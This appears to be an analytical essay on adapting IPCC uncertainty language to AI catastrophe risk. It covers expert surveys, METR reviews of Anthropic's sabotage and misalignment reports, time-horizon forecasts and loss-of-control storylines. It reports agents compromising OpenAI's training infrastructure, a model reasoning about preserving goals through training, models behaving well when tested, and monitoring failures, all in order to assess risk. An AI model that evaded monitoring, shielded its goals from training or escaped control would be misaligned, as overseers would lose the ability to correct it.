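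In Field's survey, the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Field concludes that better communication of such concepts should come first. However, people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, so the survey can't show that learning the concepts would change anyone's mind. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

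The two clusters suggest that experts disagree about how AI works as well as about the numbers. This meets the IPCC's first criterion for deep uncertainty, the lack of an agreed conceptual model. The disagreement also makes averages hard to interpret. If half of a group puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half at 30%, the average is about 15%, which is nobody's estimate.

### Why "low-likelihood" would take a side

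AI catastrophe arguably counts as a low-likelihood outcome. At least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put its probability at 5% or below, which the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely". Even the mean estimate of 16.2% would count as "unlikely".

But using the label on this basis would treat a poll as a finding. For sea level, the IPCC did not adopt the experts' percentiles as its own probabilities, even though those experts, unlike the AI researchers, had answered test questions. Calling the outcome low-likelihood would favor the median answer over the far higher answers of a considerable minority, without evidence that the minority was wrong. Calling it likely would have even less support.

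The wording would also influence readers. Juanchich and colleagues found that "the likelihood is low" makes most people think of reasons why an event will not happen.

"Probability not well known" describes how well anyone has established the probability and leaves open whether the number is high or low. The spread of expert estimates is evidence for this description. It is not completely neutral, since Yampolskiy and LeCun would presumably both reject it, each believing that the evidence points clearly one way.

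A harder objection is that the phrase fits any imaginable disaster, such as an alien invasion, for which nobody has a well-founded probability either. An assessment therefore also has to give reasons for taking the outcome seriously. For loss of control, the laboratory experiments and the OpenAI incident provide some, because they show parts of the mechanism in real AI systems.

The separate terms that some scientists proposed at the Paris workshop would suit AI better than the IPCC's label "low-likelihood, high-impact". The IPCC defines that label broadly enough that an AI assessment could use it for an outcome of unknown probability, but most readers will see the label without the definition.

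### When reviewers find a low risk but doubt their methods

AI companies also assess their own systems. Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its Claude models could contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was "very low but not negligible". *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) accepted the same conclusion for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, judging that Anthropic had not adequately supported another "very low" rating.

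In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in a report described in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR reviewed the report in October (*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because their capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

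METR concludes that the risk is probably low, but that the support for this judgement is limited. In AR6's terms, the first is a statement of likelihood and the second a statement of confidence. Under the IPCC's usual rule, authors would therefore leave out the likelihood term and state their level of confidence that the models would not cause a catastrophe, in a sentence closer to AR6's on the Atlantic circulation.

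Neither scale fully captures the doubt about detection. To see why this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that a company's models pose a high risk, and that when the risk is low, reviewers call it low 90% of the time.

| Chance that reviewers would call a high risk "low" | Chance that the risk is high after they call it "low" |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 14.3% |
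| 90% | 20% |

A finding of "low" is very reassuring if reviewers would usually notice a high risk, but it is weak evidence if they would usually miss one. In the last row, it is no evidence, because reviewers would be equally likely to call the risk low whether it was low or high. An assessment should therefore report both its findings and how likely its methods were to detect a high risk.

How long a low rating lasts also depends on the reason for it. A rating based on limited capabilities can become outdated when the company trains its next model. METR's judgement is compatible with Christiano's warning because METR assessed one company's models in July 2026, while Christiano was speaking about the whole field over the next three years.

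### Whether to leave out the number

A single probability for loss of control would look more precise than the evidence allows, and people would probably repeat it without its caveats. Kauk shows how such figures might spread. He asked 241 AI language models the 2023 survey question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had written. Someone who asked several chatbots could wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

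Governments can also do some planning without estimating the probability of losing control. Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need if, for example, an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented cloud computers. The government would need to know who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and whether that agency would have the legal power to shut the computers down. It could answer these questions whether it thought the chance of such an event was 1% or 50%. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a set of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they rated up to 12 of the 13 as both necessary and without a substitute, so a single gap could cause the response to fail. They treat these results as illustrations because no capability had more than two ratings.

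It could not so easily decide how much to spend on the answers. Leaving out every number also hides information that readers need. "Experts disagree" could describe a few dissenters or an even split, and it could describe estimates of 1% and 3% or of 1% and 70%. Readers who find no number may supply their own, as many did for the Atlantic circulation.

The IPCC published low-confidence percentiles for sea level, which suggests a better option than giving a single probability or none. The International AI Safety Report could similarly publish the spread of expert estimates, with the date and exact wording of each question, and state that they are opinions whose accuracy nobody has been able to test. For the 2023 survey, it would print the range of 0% to 70% beside the median of 5%.

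## Writing an AI catastrophe in the IPCC's form

Researchers have measured how fast AI capabilities grow, but they have no record of people losing control of advanced AI from which to estimate how often it happens. An assessment could therefore treat capability growth much as AR6 treated climate sensitivity, giving a range and a storyline for outcomes beyond it. For loss of control, it would need to list the conditions under which it could happen, describe the consequences if it did, and identify warning signs. The indented drafts below and their ratings are illustrations. No assessment body has issued them, and experts could reasonably rate the evidence differently.

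### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of growth is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, then has AI agents attempt each task six times. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance falls to 50%.

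A horizon of 27 hours therefore describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

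Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. The people who set the times knew little about each project beforehand, so a 27-hour task is one that would take a newly hired professional 27 hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### A range for November 2027

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is 27 × 2^(t/d) hours.

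| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 270 hours |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | Trend since 2023 on METR's earlier tasks | 190 hours (130–290) |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | Trend for 2019–2025 on METR's earlier tasks | 100 hours (80–130) |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate from March 2025 | 90 hours |

The two middle doubling times appear in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The figures in brackets follow from their 95% confidence intervals. An entry that used the fastest and slowest rates could read:

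> If the time horizon of public AI models on well-specified software tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 to 7 months, it will reach about 90–270 hours by November 2027, or roughly two to seven weeks of full-time human work. There is medium confidence in the rate of growth and low confidence in the level. The ends of the range come from the two doubling times and are not percentiles.

The separate confidence ratings reflect a reanalysis of METR's data by ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would widen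 the range for November 2027 to about 40–630 hours.

The draft gives no likelihood term. The IPCC had four lines of evidence for climate sensitivity, whereas this range depends on one organisation's tasks.

Earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th–80th percentile range of 15–40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged this much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours when the previous record was about five. METR's November figure is close to her original median. This suggests that assessors should be slow to redraw a range after a single new model, although the figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks and so doesn't show that her first forecast was right.

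### A storyline beyond the range

Growth would exceed the range if AI systems sped up AI research enough to make each doubling shorter than the last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three stages: more capable AI does more research work, which raises the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI.

The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

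Suppose, as an invented example, that the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since November 2026 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 months | 3.6 | 54 hours |
| 2 | 2.9 months | 6.5 | 108 hours |
| 3 | 2.3 months | 8.8 | 216 hours |
| 4 | 1.8 months | 10.6 | 432 hours |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 12.1 | 864 hours |

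The horizon after a year would be about three times the top of the range. An entry for this storyline could read:

> AI systems take over most AI research, experiments do not run short of computing power, and no company or government deliberately slows development. The time horizon then passes 800 hours, about five months of full-time human work, by the end of 2027. Nobody has assessed the probability of this storyline.

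The table assumes that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, which cannot hold for long because infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 18 months (3.6 ÷ 0.2). Something would have to slow the process before then, most obviously a shortage of computing power, since researchers still have to test ideas by running experiments on a limited number of chips. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that computing power holds back progress, but that it could still do so later. A planner would want a second storyline in which computing power does hold back progress and growth falls below the range.

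The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did have a probability distribution for this kind of acceleration, and it performed badly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. The miss doesn't prove that their model was wrong, since events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, but they took it as a reason to look for errors. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027.

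### How AI growth differs from warming

A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming whatever the starting temperature. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no such scale, so nobody can say whether one improvement is twice as large as another. Time horizons are measured in hours, but equal steps in hours need not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports an analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in which going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The step from 27 hours to 270 could be harder or easier than either. Climate models also rest on physical laws that hold at temperatures nobody has measured, whereas METR's curve is a fit to past results.

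Time horizons measured on benchmarks may also not carry over to messy real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google, defining a horizon as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's newer tests include some work that requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. These results are good reasons to state which tasks a range covers, as the draft does, but they do not show that growth on those tasks has slowed.

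Climate scientists could also use evidence from ice ages to rule out very high values of climate sensitivity. But METR's record begins in 2019, and no known physical law sets a ceiling on AI capability anywhere near present levels. This matters less for a forecast of a year or two, because the supply of chips and electricity and the time that experiments take limit how fast AI can improve, even if they place no useful limit on how capable it eventually becomes. An AI entry should therefore cover a much shorter period than the IPCC's projections to 2100. A storyline doesn't need a ceiling, and AR6 gave none for sea level.

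Outsiders can check the IPCC's reasoning because it assesses published research, but some of the most important evidence about AI belongs to companies. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, the company said, the evidence could help competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. An IPCC-style assessment of AI could do the same for each finding and assign lower confidence where readers cannot check the evidence.

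The range of time horizons describes one of the conditions for a catastrophe, but a long time horizon is not itself a harm, just as 5°C of warming is not itself a flood.

### What loss of control would require

One route to loss of control requires four conditions: AI systems can do AI research without human help, some of them have unintended goals that survive training, monitoring fails to detect those goals, and people respond too late. The IPCC rates evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the same terms can describe the evidence on each condition from 2026 studies.

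The evidence that AI agents can do research without human help is robust for short tasks and limited for whole projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes what the company calls an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the follow-up found that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. It also found that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

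There is only limited evidence that unintended goals can survive training. Højmark and Newman (2026), two researchers at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, read transcripts from GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reports that the model occasionally reasoned, without being prompted to, about how its actions might affect its later training. A model with bad goals would need this ability to preserve them by behaving well during training. In the examples they found, however, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it took to be the ones its developers wanted, so the study does not show unintended goals surviving training.

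The evidence that monitoring could fail is stronger, perhaps medium. OpenAI warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that safety work might not keep pace. After the incident involving Hugging Face, the company expanded its monitoring coverage. METR's October review had found Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It is hard to judge from one case whether people would respond too late. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. This timely response counts against the condition. But OpenAI also found that restricting one model can have little effect on the total amount of training. In August, it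 placed new security restrictions on a model called Astra. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed. A government that restricted only the most dangerous models might also see computing power move to other models.

An entry based on this evidence could read:

> AI systems could escape human control if they were able to do AI research unaided, had unintended goals that survived training, evaded monitoring and acted before people could respond. Researchers have observed parts of the first three conditions in current systems, but have not observed all four together. Nobody has assessed the probability of this route, and people could also lose control in other ways.

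### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a similar list of six premises and estimated the chance of each coming true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced skills | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
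| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still seem worth using | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. The probabilities can be multiplied because each is conditional on the premises before it. AR6 could not multiply probabilities in this way for its conditions for a high climate sensitivity, because it had assessed each condition separately without establishing how they were related.

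The result still depends heavily on judgement. If both of the 40% figures were 20%, the product would be 1.3%, and if they were 60%, it would be about 12%. Several companies are now openly trying to build such systems, so a reader in 2026 might set the first two premises at 100%, which would raise the product to about 10% with Carlsmith's other figures unchanged. Carlsmith had already raised his own estimate to more than 10% by May 2022.

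Carlsmith's method lets two people who disagree about the total find the premise they disagree on, which is harder with a list without numbers. Its weakness is that readers remember the 5% total and forget the premises. An assessment could ask many experts for a probability for each premise and publish the spread of answers without multiplying them into a total. This would also show which premises deserve more research. On Carlsmith's figures, these are the premises about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop unsafe ones from gaining power.

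### Consequences if control were lost

Nobody can simulate a loss of control, so a statement of its consequences has to rest on argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers one way to structure that argument. It separates human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and examines what would have to fail before each could occur.

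Extinction needs the longest chain of failures. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even after a global disaster, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster, and people might even stay prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path, and they give no probability. An entry that followed their approach could read:

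> If AI systems capable of independent research escaped human control and people could not regain it, nobody could reliably correct the systems' errors or stop them from pursuing unintended goals. The systems could seriously disrupt computer networks and the services that depend on them (medium confidence). They could also permanently disempower humanity or cause its extinction, but evidence for the further steps required is limited (low confidence).

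The first sentence is almost true by definition, and the rest describe only what could happen. The entry is therefore less informative than AR6's statement about the Atlantic circulation, but it still distinguishes loss of control from extinction.

### Warning signs that an AI system might hide

The four conditions also suggest what to watch for. The ratings in this table are the illustrative ones above.

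| Condition | Evidence in 2026 | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do research unaided | Robust for short tasks, limited for whole projects | Agents complete projects of several weeks without intervention |
| Unintended goals survive training | Limited | Models reason about protecting goals that their developers did not want |
| Monitoring misses them | Medium | Outsiders or accidents reveal problems that monitoring had missed |
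| People respond too late | Limited | Incidents take longer to discover and stop |

A warning sign is useful only if it leaves time to act. For a sea wall, the trigger is the rise the wall can withstand minus the expected rise during construction. AI capability has grown exponentially, so the calculation requires division:

trigger = level that requires the safeguard ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

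Suppose a government wants a new safeguard in place before the time horizon reaches 270 hours, and the safeguard takes a year to build. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, work has to start at 27 hours, which public models have already reached. If it doubles every seven months, work can wait until about 80 hours. If preparation cut the building time to three months, work could start at about 150 hours even at the faster rate. The 270-hour threshold is arbitrary, because nobody knows at what time horizon loss of control becomes likely.

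Unlike an ice shelf, an AI system might hide warning signs by behaving well when it recognises a test. The absence of a warning sign is then weak evidence of safety, which is why METR's finding of low risk at Anthropic was only partly reassuring. Assessors could rely more on signs that the system does not report itself, such as how often people have to intervene, how much computing power a company uses and who discovered each incident. These signs are less direct measures of danger than a model's reasoning, so both are worth collecting.

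Some signs may also be visible at first and become hard to see later. GLM-5.3's reasoning about training appeared in text that people could read. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, and urge companies to disclose it when they find it. A company that finds it has a commercial reason to stay quiet, so a legal duty to report might work better than a request.

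### Harm without a decisive moment

The four-condition list begins with an AI system that acts against people's wishes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of catastrophe "decisive", because it involves a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. She contrasts it with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and mass surveillance gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

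None of the four conditions has to hold for this to happen. Every AI system could do what its owner wants, leaving monitors nothing to find. The harm would come from the combined effect of many systems, much as several moderate changes in Antarctica could together produce an extreme rise in sea level. An assessment therefore needs a second storyline:

> People hand more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper and usually better. The people who could have taken the work back retire or lose practice, while fraud and false information make institutions harder to trust. A financial crisis or a war then causes failures that nobody has the skill or authority to repair anymore. Nobody has assessed the probability of this storyline.

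One warning sign for this storyline would be that hospitals, banks or power companies can no longer operate when their AI systems fail. A regulator could test for this by switching the systems off for a day, much as banks already rehearse for power cuts.

The accumulative view is harder to test than the decisive one, because almost any harm from AI could count as a step towards collapse and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for others to work out. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right and the ability to replace the systems they rely on. But climate scientists did not know the exact threshold for the Atlantic circulation either, and they still had a mechanism to study. Evidence that losing skills or trust slows recovery from a crisis would support the second storyline.

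### Is *AI 2027* a storyline?

The best-known published account of an AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors released in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research. In one ending, the systems escape control and kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

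Like an IPCC storyline, *AI 2027* gives a consistent sequence of events, and readers can ask whether each step follows from the last. But *AI 2027* presents that sequence as its authors' best guess at what would happen, whereas the IPCC presents a storyline as something that could happen. The year in the title also invites readers to treat the scenario as a prediction.

The evidence so far on the scenario's accuracy is mixed. Lifland and colleagues, some of whom wrote the scenario, calculate that AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam finds that the tasks AI can handle in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it can handle 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. These findings need not conflict, because Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of the overall pace at Anthropic, while Naam measured reliability on everyday work at two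 other companies.

Even a good guess about a long sequence of events is probably wrong somewhere. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely when it has invented names, dates and conversations, because these make the events easier to imagine. The same bias led people to rate a flood caused by an earthquake as more probable than a flood from any cause.

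The detail has some value because authors must explain who would notice a problem and who would have the authority to act. The UN panel's critics complained that accounts of misaligned AI leave out the managers, and a scenario with characters is less likely to omit them. An assessment could keep this benefit and reduce the bias by publishing several storylines of similar length, including some in which safeguards work. It could also mark the few steps each outcome depends on, and leave out exact dates and invented companies.

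### Publishing when the subject reacts

AI companies, unlike ice sheets, respond to what is written about them. A warning might persuade them to slow down, and the forecast would then look wrong because they had acted on it. A company might also hurry after reading that a rival had nearly automated its research. The IPCC faces a similar problem because its reports influence emissions, and it deals with this by projecting warming separately for each emissions scenario. AI forecasters can do the same. Lifland and colleagues, for example, state that their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A fuller assessment would add figures for a world in which governments and companies agree to slow down.

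AI models may also learn from the assessment, because companies train them on published text. The assessment should therefore describe warning signs in general terms, and only the people who run particular tests should get the details of those tests. Withholding the details makes the tests harder for outsiders to check, a problem that a climate assessment doesn't have.

Timing is the hardest part of the IPCC's process to copy. Working Group I published its last two assessments eight years apart, in 2013 and 2021. As of October 2026, governments had not agreed on a timetable for the next one. Some want the main reports in time for a UN review of climate action due in 2028, while others want to give authors more time. At the recent rate measured by METR, the time horizon of AI models would grow about tenfold during a one-year delay.

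An AI assessment would do better to separate the parts that go out of date quickly from the rest. The definitions, the conditions for losing control and the storylines could stay the same for several years, and a large group of experts could review them thoroughly. A smaller team could update the figures and evidence ratings every few months, and sooner after a serious incident. The UN panel's September brief on the OpenAI incident is a precedent for this kind of short update.

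Frequent updates can mislead too. Van de Wal and colleagues warned coastal planners that responding to every new study could make them change course repeatedly, and AI forecasts have already swung back and forth. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues expected it in 2027, mainly because of one METR report whose key evidence outsiders could not see. An assessment team could publish new measurements as they arrive but change its ratings only when a second source of evidence supports the change. It would need an exception for incidents serious enough to require an immediate response.
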